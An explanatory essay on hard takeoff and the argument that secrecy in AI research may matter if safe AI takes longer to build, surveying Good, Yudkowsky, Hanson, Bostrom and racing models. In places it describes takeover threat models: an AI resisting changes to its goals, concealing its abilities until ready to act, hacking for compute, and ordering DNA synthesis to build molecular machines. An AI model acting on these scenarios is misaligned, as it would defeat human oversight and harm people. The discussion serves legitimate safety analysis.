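# Hard takeoff and the claim that a safe AI may be harder to build than an unsafe one

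## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level ability to far superhuman ability, too fast for anyone else to catch up or respond. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Most discussion of hard takeoff concerns whether it could happen and how dangerous it would be, but the idea also bears on whether AI laboratories should publish their work. If takeoff is hard, and a safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes its methods may help the least careful developer finish first.

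The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), days after OpenAI's founders promised to make their work available to everyone. One of those founders, Ilya Sutskever, restated it in a January 2016 email to the others and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. Elon Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released after he sued the company.

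The question has become more practical since then. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of its rival Anthropic.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Takeoff is hard.
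2. A safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one.
3. Publication shortens the lead that careful developers have over careless ones.
4. Whoever finishes first settles the outcome.

Therefore careful developers should withhold their methods as powerful AI comes near.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If takeoff is gradual, a careless developer who finishes first still has rivals and governments close behind, with time to act. If safety takes no extra time, the careful developer is at no disadvantage in a close race. And if finishing first doesn't determine the long-term outcome, a bad start can be corrected later.

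Whether the argument favours secrecy also depends on timing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argues that if advanced AI is still far off, early openness does little harm, because whatever a laboratory releases today would probably have spread anyway by the final stage. But he also notes a drawback. A laboratory that keeps the option of closing later cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

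### Takeoff and what drives it

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Most current authors don't limit the term to one program rewriting its own code. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes an AI that builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can also take place across a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers. The process is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An AI that helps with research is therefore not yet evidence of a sustained loop, however much of the code it writes.

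An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady" progress of recent years. They think the preliminary evidence, though mixed, suggests it is possible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided over whether it can happen.

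Writers disagree about how fast a takeoff must be to count as "hard". *AI Takeoff*, an archived wiki page from the discussion forum LessWrong, allows minutes, days or months. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years, and a slow one of decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists these three speeds. A two-month takeoff would be hard by the wiki's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. For the argument about publication, the exact duration matters less than whether anyone has time to catch up or respond, so "hard" here means too fast for anyone to do either. A soft takeoff takes years, and several developers stay near the front throughout.

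### What it means to settle the outcome

Bostrom calls a winning lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Such an advantage could lead to lock-in, where the most powerful AI, or whoever controls it, fixes outcomes that others can no longer change.

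The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed a dissent to the same page. New technologies usually spread, he argued, because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and a small group with a better tool still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano thought this conceivable but unlikely. In the comments, however, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could well produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. So much of their disagreement is really about the speed of takeoff, and the claim that the first to finish settles everything has little support of its own if takeoff turns out to be soft. (An AI could of course do enormous damage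 without ending up in charge of anything. That would be a reason for care even in a soft takeoff, but a weaker reason for secrecy.)

### Two dangers

A powerful AI could do harm because a person uses it to do so, or because nobody controls it. Bostrom treats these as separate problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions who hold such systems to use them for the common good.

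Openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI, as OpenAI's founders hoped. But it also tightens the race between developers, which makes it harder for any of them to stop and work on control. Alexander objected that the founders talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI as though somebody would certainly be able to control it. He modelled the situation as a race between a developer who tests for as long as safety requires and one who simply wants to be first.

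The careless developer in this argument may intend only good and still release an AI that they cannot control. Losing control of an AI and deliberately misusing one have different remedies. Many people with AIs of their own might restrain one person who misuses an AI. It is much less clear that many AIs would restrain one that had escaped control, since, as Bostrom notes, systems built from the same published code may all contain the same flaw.

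Secrecy also carries a political danger. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced systems could threaten existing institutions, for instance through targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. Withholding methods reduces the number of people who could make the fatal mistake, but it also concentrates power in the people who have those methods.

### Four things a laboratory can publish

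"Openness" covers several different acts, and the argument does not bear equally on all of them.

The easiest kind of openness to defend is publishing safety methods, which are techniques for keeping an AI under control and for checking whether they have worked. Bostrom thinks this openness "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. This condition is important because a technique that makes a system more obedient may also make it more useful, and a safety paper may reveal how the underlying system works.

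The argument is mainly about AI science and code, which include algorithms, experimental findings and the software that applies them. Bostrom reasons that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, and more developers will be near the front. Publication would therefore narrow a careful developer's lead but not necessarily remove it. A developer with far more computing power could still be well ahead, whether it is careful or careless.

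Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does. When a developer releases them as "open weights", anyone with the hardware can run the model and retrain it. Releasing weights gives people a finished system, including people who could never have paid to train it, whereas publishing science or code helps a rival build one. Bostrom's 2016 list of kinds of openness (science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals) does not include weights.

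Finally, there is evidence about progress, meaning what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and why. Bostrom's verdict on openness about capabilities was mixed, since it helps society prepare but may, in some models, make the race worse. It can be hard to decide what to disclose, because the rate of progress is a warning that outsiders can use, but its cause may be a piece of AI science. In November 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR, which had reviewed internal data at Anthropic, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and also said that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

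### The arithmetic of a lead

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. The notation and numbers are an original illustration, and no published estimate lies behind them.

The lead, L, is the time by which a careful developer is ahead of the nearest careless one. The safety delay, S, is the extra time the careful developer needs to make its system safe. If the careful developer has a working but unsafe system today, it will have a safe one in S months, and its rival will have a working system in L months. The careful developer therefore finishes first if S is less than L, by L − S months.

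| What the careful developer does | S (months) | L (months) | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 12 | 18 | The careful developer, by 6 months |
| Publishes everything | 12 | 6 | The careless developer, by 6 months |
| Publishes everything, and outside help shortens the safety work | 4 | 6 | The careful developer, by 2 months |

The closest precedent is Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is working. In a tight race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. Leads of the size in the table are plausible. Grace's summary of Bostrom's book puts the gap between leading projects and their followers at a few months to a few years in some historical examples.

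Whether a six-month margin matters depends on the takeoff time, T, which runs from the first system able to improve itself to one that gives a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose each developer's takeoff begins when its system is ready. If T is two months, the first developer has held a decisive advantage for four months by the time the other developer's system is ready. If T is three years, the first developer is only a sixth of the way through its takeoff by then, and the margin is probably not decisive.

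The "probably" is there because an accelerating takeoff widens the gap between leader and follower. If a developer's ability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the number of months since its takeoff began, its growth becomes steeper as t approaches T. With T at 36 months and a follower six months behind, the leader is 1.2 times as able as the follower when the follower starts, twice as able by month 30 of the leader's takeoff, and seven times as able by month 35. According to Grace, Bostrom made the same point, that a project starting just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. A takeoff longer than the margin gives others a chance to respond, but the leader may still pull far ahead.

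### What the arithmetic leaves out

The largest omission is that the careless developer in the table never spends a day on safety, however short the delay would be. Real developers may be careless only because safety work takes so long. A company that would refuse a delay of twelve months might accept one of two weeks, and if published safety methods shortened the delay that much, it could finish first with a much safer system. This is a strong reason to treat safety methods differently from the rest. But the methods would have to work on other people's systems, and Bostrom says an adequate solution to the control problem may depend on the details of the particular AI.

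S measures only time, while the broader term "alignment tax" covers any performance, money or time given up to make a system safe. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with such a system could finish well ahead of its rivals and still be overtaken.

S does not stay fixed either. Publication may shorten it, as in the last row of the table, because outsiders may see risks that a laboratory's own staff have convinced themselves aren't there. AI systems could also shorten it, because, as Chan and colleagues note, they may speed up safety research. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement may speed up capabilities more than safety research, in which case safety work would fall further behind even as it got faster.

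L depends on much besides publication. Staff take ideas with them when they change employers, and thieves may copy what a laboratory withholds. L also depends on the number of competitors, since only the nearest careless one counts. Bostrom expects at least one team in a large enough pool to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The argument also requires that a careful developer be in front to begin with. If a careless one already leads, L is negative and careful developers have no lead to protect through secrecy.

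Perhaps the most awkward difficulty is that nobody knows S in advance. A developer who expects the safety work to take twelve months when it needs twenty-four will release an unsafe system believing it is safe. With a lead of eighteen months, that developer would finish first by six months, and the table would list the unsafe release as a win for the careful side.

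## From the intelligence explosion to a decisive lead, 1965 to 2014

### Good's machine and its condition

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

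He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine may manage only a slightly better one, and the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. The improvement never stops, but no machine in the series is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. For an explosion, each gain must make possible another of roughly the same proportion, and the time between gains must not keep growing. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the first condition the proportionality thesis, and much of the dispute over hard takeoff is about whether it holds.

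Good had been thinking about control for some years before he wrote the line about docility. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described the explosion and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) added that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, he expected them to link themselves into one. Turing had been gloomier, saying in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, according to Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

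The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had passed over the hard part. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile and objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he did not weigh that urgency against the time it might take to make the machine docile.

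### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local takeoff

The claim that a safe machine is harder to build than an unsafe one comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He also made the fullest early case for a takeoff that is both sudden and local, where "local" means that one project gets far ahead of all the others.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every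 two minutes, slowly enough for him to shut it down after 28 minutes, but only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium, but the example shows that the growth of a feedback loop depends on both the size of the return and the time it takes to arrive.

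He considers several possibilities for AI. Returns on thinking might be logarithmic, a case he calls a fizzle. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself then gets back about 6.9 units, and if it adds those to the original 1,000 and repeats the process, it gets back 6.915. Or returns might resemble those of the world economy, where k is slightly above 1, so that AI gradually speeds up growth and no single system matters much. In the explosive case, k is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or buy or steal time on other people's computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

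Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns comes from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more searching, one might expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken about ten times as long as the previous step from *Australopithecus*, but it didn't. *Homo erectus* also did not help to design *Homo sapiens*, whereas an AI could use each improvement to help make the next. This is some evidence against a steep barrier below human intelligence, but weaker evidence about what lies above it. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and warns that what is hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers.

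Yudkowsky also thinks that Good set the starting point too high, because an AI only has to be good at designing AI to improve itself, not better than people at everything. He guesses that the threshold lies between an improved version of today's self-optimising software and many fast-thinking copies of John von Neumann, and he says that this range is based mostly on ignorance.

Large returns could go to one project or be shared among many. In Yudkowsky's extreme version of a local takeoff, there are only a few leading projects, and they publish little of their research. Their AIs differ so much in design that an improvement to one is of no use to another. One project then finds a better algorithm that carries its AI past the threshold, and the AI's abilities jump late in the process, for example when it works out how to build molecular machinery. A rival that was seven days behind can no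 longer catch up, and the leading AI can shut it down. At the opposite extreme, many projects run similar AIs, trade improvements and stay close together. Yudkowsky leaned toward the local version, chiefly because he expected the returns to be large enough to outweigh everything else. If someone found a trick that led to superintelligence within five seconds, friendly relations between laboratories would hardly matter, because nobody else would find the trick in the same five seconds.

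### Why a safe AI might be harder to build

Yudkowsky had set out the danger earlier, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a map of all possible minds, on which all human minds fit inside one tiny circle. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Developers therefore can't assume an AI will want what they would want in its place, so someone has to give it the right goals deliberately.

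The target for a safe AI is also narrow. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that human values are complicated, so an instruction such as "make humans happy" leaves out most of what people care about. He compares a nearly correct specification to a telephone number with nine-tenths of the digits right, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended person. If he is correct, a project that is somewhat better than its rivals at safety may still achieve nothing, because it has to pass a threshold.

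Engineers do not choose minds at random, so the fact that most possible minds would be hostile or indifferent is weak evidence about the ones people would try to build. A better argument for this claim is that developers may not be able to tell what they have built. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who put together working algorithms without understanding why they work, and who believe on equally vague grounds that the result will be friendly. He says that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't fatal if the researchers know that they don't know. The careless developer in the publication argument is often in the same position as the researchers Yudkowsky imagines.

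Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but Yudkowsky doubted that AI developers would always be able to. An AI that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because after the change it would do less to achieve the original one. (The same reasoning implies that an AI with good goals would keep them.) Developers can overrule a weak AI but not one that has gone through a hard takeoff, so its goals have to be right the first time. This argument depends almost entirely on a fast takeoff, because if AI improves gradually, developers will see weaker systems go wrong and have the chance to correct them.

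Yudkowsky answered in the 2008 chapter that it is better to prepare for a sudden takeoff. A plan made for slow growth fails catastrophically if there is a sharp jump, while technical work done for a sharp jump is still useful if none occurs. This is a fair argument for technical work, but it does not apply to secrecy, which has its own drawbacks in a slow takeoff because it prevents outsiders from checking the work.

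The claim about development time appears in a footnote to the 2013 report. A careful project may want its AI to prove that a change to its own code preserves the important features of its design. The AI would then have to be good at computer science before its developers let it modify itself. A less careful project could let a cruder AI start modifying itself at once. Yudkowsky writes that this difference would probably delay the careful project a great deal, and would be a significant handicap even if it had more hardware or smarter researchers. He allows that a careful AI might make some improvements early if its developers can show that a whole class of changes is harmless. He does not estimate the delay in months or years.

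A simpler reason to expect some delay is that a safe AI has to meet all the requirements that an unsafe one does and some further ones, so other things being equal it can't be quicker to build. But we can't infer from this how much longer it takes. The difference will be small if even a careless developer needs most of the same control techniques to get useful work out of the AI at all.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the danger written down, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He had to reconstruct the argument himself, and his version had a "probably" at each step. The 2013 report partly addresses his complaint about takeoff, but it offers only a plausible mechanism, and no data, for the length of the safety delay.

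### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about all this on a shared blog in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts. ("Foom" is a nickname for hard takeoff.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. As a real case, he offered Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his very capable team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but it never came close to displacing anybody, and by the early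 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson did not think the team had missed a few key ideas. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who make and use them.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop lacked its most important step, since better software did not give the team better brains. He thought the rise of humans was the closer precedent, because each gain in intelligence could feed back into what followed.

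Yudkowsky and Hanson both saw that much depends on whether improvements spread. Yudkowsky points out that China was growing at about 8% a year when Australia was growing at about 3%, although the most advanced economy ought to pull further ahead if knowledge produces more knowledge. He explains that China could import what others had already worked out, whereas chimpanzees could import nothing from our ancestors' genes and so fell ever further behind. Hanson saw a similar pattern over a longer period. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

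The disagreement was less about speed than one might expect. Hanson has predicted that once machines can do human work, the world economy will double in size every month to a year, which is extraordinarily fast by historical standards. But he expected this to happen to the whole economy at once. A shared takeoff would not necessarily be safe for people either. Yudkowsky points out that AIs could trade improvements among themselves, while humans, who cannot install the new algorithms in their own heads, would be like a country that refuses all foreign investment.

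As evidence, Hanson wanted a precedent, a case in which a small team had suddenly gained power through tools that improved one another, and he said he couldn't recall any. Yudkowsky distrusted historical parallels and wanted to know how much ability a given amount of thinking, computing or evolutionary search had produced in the past. They agreed that how easily one AI project can use another's improvements, which anyone could check, was evidence about whether takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky had been impressed by how incompatible different approaches to AI were, but by 2013 he conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, and that this had moved him significantly toward taking Hanson's picture seriously.

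Later evidence is mixed. Most leading language models now use the same basic architecture, the transformer, as one would expect from Hanson's argument about shared standards, and a developer can train one model on the outputs of another. But the largest laboratories have stopped publishing many of their methods, and only a few of them can afford the biggest training runs. Yudkowsky listed both as conditions for a local takeoff.

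His list implies that if leading projects withhold their research, one of them is more likely to end up far ahead of the rest, which is awkward for anyone who favours secrecy. In 2008 Hanson drew the policy conclusion that people who fear domination by one competitor should promote whatever makes the competitors more equal, such as information leaks and shared standards. The same fear can also support secrecy, if one expects a single winner anyway and has good reason to think it will be careful. Yudkowsky thought the matter might be close enough for policy to decide it, by giving a "nice" project enough money, computers and talent to stay ahead of the others.

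### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put these questions into one formula in 2014:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. The system's intelligence, I, rises at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance.

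The effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first the AI contributes almost nothing. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which it contributes as much as everybody else together. Past that point, making the AI more intelligent noticeably increases the total effort, which makes the AI more intelligent still.

Suppose first that recalcitrance is constant and that the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. Then dI/dt = I/k, where k is a fixed number of months (unrelated to Fermi's k), and intelligence grows exponentially. If k is 13 months, the AI's intelligence doubles every nine months.

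Bostrom's other case starts from the record of computing. Suppose that people have been doubling a system's capability every 18 months with a constant effort, c. Constant effort gives exponential growth only if the system becomes easier to improve as it gets better, so recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I, and dI/dt = cI. Now let the AI add its own effort on top, while recalcitrance continues to fall in the same way:

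dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover I equals c. The equation can then be solved exactly, and it gives

I = c × x/(1 − x), where x = 2^(t/18 − 1)

and t is the number of months since the crossover. At the start x is one half. At 18 months it reaches 1, the bottom of the fraction becomes zero and I becomes infinite. The table compares the two cases. Both grow at the same rate at the crossover.

| Intelligence, relative to the crossover | Months needed, constant recalcitrance | Months needed, falling recalcitrance |
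|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 times | 89.7 | 17.97 |

The process can't continue to infinity. Bostrom expected physical limits to stop it at some point, but how far it gets before then still matters.

The two curves also have very different consequences for a rival. Suppose that a second project follows the same path one week later and learns nothing from the first. With constant recalcitrance the leader is always just under 2% ahead. With falling recalcitrance, the leader is about ten times as intelligent as the follower by the time it reaches the last row of the table. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead therefore makes sense on the second curve and not on the first. (Exponential growth could also produce a large gap, but only if the doublings came so fast that several of them fitted into the week.)

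The formula is close to a definition, because the only way to measure recalcitrance is to divide effort by progress. Intelligence also has no natural unit. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a steady, linear rise in its rating. The same progress is exponential when measured in calculations and linear when measured in rating points, and no fact about chess makes either one the true measure of intelligence.

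The outcome also depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, then once the AI is doing all the work, its intelligence grows only as the square of time. If it rises in direct proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. The inference from the record of computing also assumes that human effort was constant. The research effort behind faster chips grew over the decades, although much more slowly than the chips improved. Had it grown just as fast, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and the second case would become the first.

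Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were therefore more important than the algebra. A project might lack one crucial insight for years and then find it. By then there might be enough spare computing power to run the new AI much faster or in many copies, which he called a hardware overhang. An AI that had just learned to read well could also absorb a large part of what people have written. He thought a takeoff of days or months more likely than one lasting decades. Others who worried about AI disagreed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expects a soft takeoff in which many sectors of society adapt together, though it doesn't rule out a hard takeoff by a single project. Paul Christiano and others later built a much fuller case for gradual takeoff.

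### From a fast takeoff to a decisive advantage

Even if takeoff is fast, the leader still has to stay ahead while it happens and then turn superior intelligence into power over everyone else.

On the first of these, Bostrom relied on historical leads of months or years, which are longer than a takeoff of days or weeks. But the races he had in mind were for things like bombs and rockets, which a follower still had to build even after a spy had described them. Someone who steals a copy of an AI needs only computers to run it. In the calculation above, the leader loses its one-week lead if the follower can copy its work on day six.

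A takeoff that lasts a year or more also gives outsiders time to notice. Bostrom expected a promising project to attract money and attention, some of which would go to its rivals. A government might take the project over. The frontrunner could try to hide what it had, though that seems harder over 18 months than over a weekend. Bostrom also describes an AI that conceals its abilities until it is ready to act.

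The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not use this lead to take over the world. Bostrom discusses this monopoly and gives several reasons why a human government might not press such an advantage. The attempt could fail or cost too much, and the people who would have to carry it out might object. He thought that an AI bent on a single goal could have fewer reservations. But the length of a lead is a poor measure of what its holder can do with it. Even four years' lead in the most destructive weapon ever built was perhaps not a decisive advantage in his sense, since the early stockpile was small and the Soviet army was large.

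Yudkowsky's account of how an AI gets from thinking to acting is the most concrete, and it has been partly tested. The AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build better molecular machines and finally its own factories. Protein structure prediction was a famous unsolved problem when he wrote. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins, and no takeoff followed. The program could do nothing else, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is far from designing a working factory. A university group built a comparable, somewhat less accurate system within months, before DeepMind had released its code. That looks more like the world Hanson described than the one Yudkowsky did. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's scenario,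 which concerns an AI with general intelligence that could go on to solve the remaining problems. But it shows that a milestone that once seemed to belong near the end of a takeoff can be reached without one, and that competitors can come close to matching it soon afterward.

Besides molecular machines, Bostrom listed other abilities that could yield power, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and making money. He argued that an AI which excelled at some of them could use them to acquire the others. An AI that is good at hacking, for example, can steal computing power and use it to improve its other abilities. This makes the route to power harder to block, but it still takes time because factories, experiments and people all take time to respond. The AI has to complete its preparations before anyone stops it or catches up, and the shorter the takeoff, the more of those preparations remain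 when it ends.

### From a decisive advantage to lock-in

Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which might be a world government, a dictator or an AI. Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton, but it would also have to last. Human regimes don't last, because dictators die, successors have their own ideas, officials disobey and rebels win.

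Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Their argument is roughly that a regime could store its goals digitally, in many copies with error correction, so that they would hardly ever change by accident. The AIs carrying out the goals would not age, and if one began to drift, others could compare it with a stored earlier version and reset it. If a new situation made the goals ambiguous, the regime could consult preserved copies of the minds that originally understood them. If AIs also did the work of soldiers and police, nobody inside the regime would be left to mutiny, and copies spread over a wide area would survive any local disaster.

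They concluded that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if the world's main economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

The argument assumes that somebody already has overwhelming power, so it can't be used to show that a fast takeoff would give anyone that power. It doesn't even need a fast takeoff, since the powers in its example could reach agreement after decades of gradual progress. It also assumes that AIs do what their designers intend. If the winner is a careless developer who has lost control of an AI, the developer's goals won't last. The AI's goals might, but the AI then faces a version of the same problem, because it has to make sure that the more capable systems it builds will share its goals. An AI that can't do this reliably may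 hesitate to build them, or may lose control too.

Another objection is that nobody can write down goals that settle every future question. Preserved minds can give an answer, but the people they were copied from never considered the question either, and two copies that have heard the arguments in a different order may disagree. The founders might then preserve only a procedure for making decisions, with results they would not have recognised. A group able to lock in the future may also prefer not to, if its members are unsure of their values or don't trust one another. That restraint could be hard to sustain, though, because whoever came next would still have the option.

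These objections make permanent lock-in less certain, but control of the world by one AI or one government for a few centuries would be bad enough to support the publication argument. Lock-in is also a risk if a careful developer wins the race, because the same stored goals, resets and loyal machines would preserve any subtle mistake in its idea of a safe AI.

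## The case against open AI research, 2013 to 2017

If the first developer to finish a powerful AI can settle the outcome for everyone else, each developer has a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win. The publication argument usually starts from one careful developer and one careless one, but in this model all the teams understand the danger and take risks only because of the race.

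### How teams trade safety for speed

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI and has no reason to take risks. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting safety. When µ is large, the more capable team usually wins even if a rival cuts safety. When µ is close to 0, a small cut in safety can decide the race, so the teams take almost no precautions.

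Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. The differences are easiest to see in an example with two teams, where e = 1, µ = 2, and the teams' capabilities happen to be 1.5 and 1.1.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The team gains nothing overall by cutting safety, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

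If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team here chooses 0.75, wins, and runs a 25% risk of disaster. Weaker teams cut safety more, because the added risk hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom expects to win.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team has to consider what the weaker one might do. With e at 1, the weaker team would rather drop every precaution than lose, which would give it a score of 1.1. To match that score, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.4. It wins narrowly and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The same two teams therefore run a risk of 0, 25% or 60%, depending only on what they know.

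Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.4, the leader could take full precautions, score 0.5 and still win. A leader that knew only its own capability would still choose 0.75, because it wouldn't know how far ahead it was.

The table gives the risk of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

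| Enmity (e) | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern "the curse of too much information". The teams are always safest when they know nothing, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. In the third row, where enmity and µ are both fairly low, the teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

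More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, and the same e and µ as in the second row, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is a race with private knowledge and a high µ. Only weak teams take chances in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

The model deals with what teams know about one another's capability, and a laboratory can reveal how well its system performs without explaining how it works. But sharing methods makes teams more alike, which can be represented roughly as a smaller µ, the parameter for differences in capability. With enmity (e) at 1 and full public knowledge, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Sharing may also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. If sharing halves e as well, the risk stays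 at 42%, because under public knowledge it depends only on the ratio of µ to e. On this reading, openness makes the race safer if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the differences between teams.

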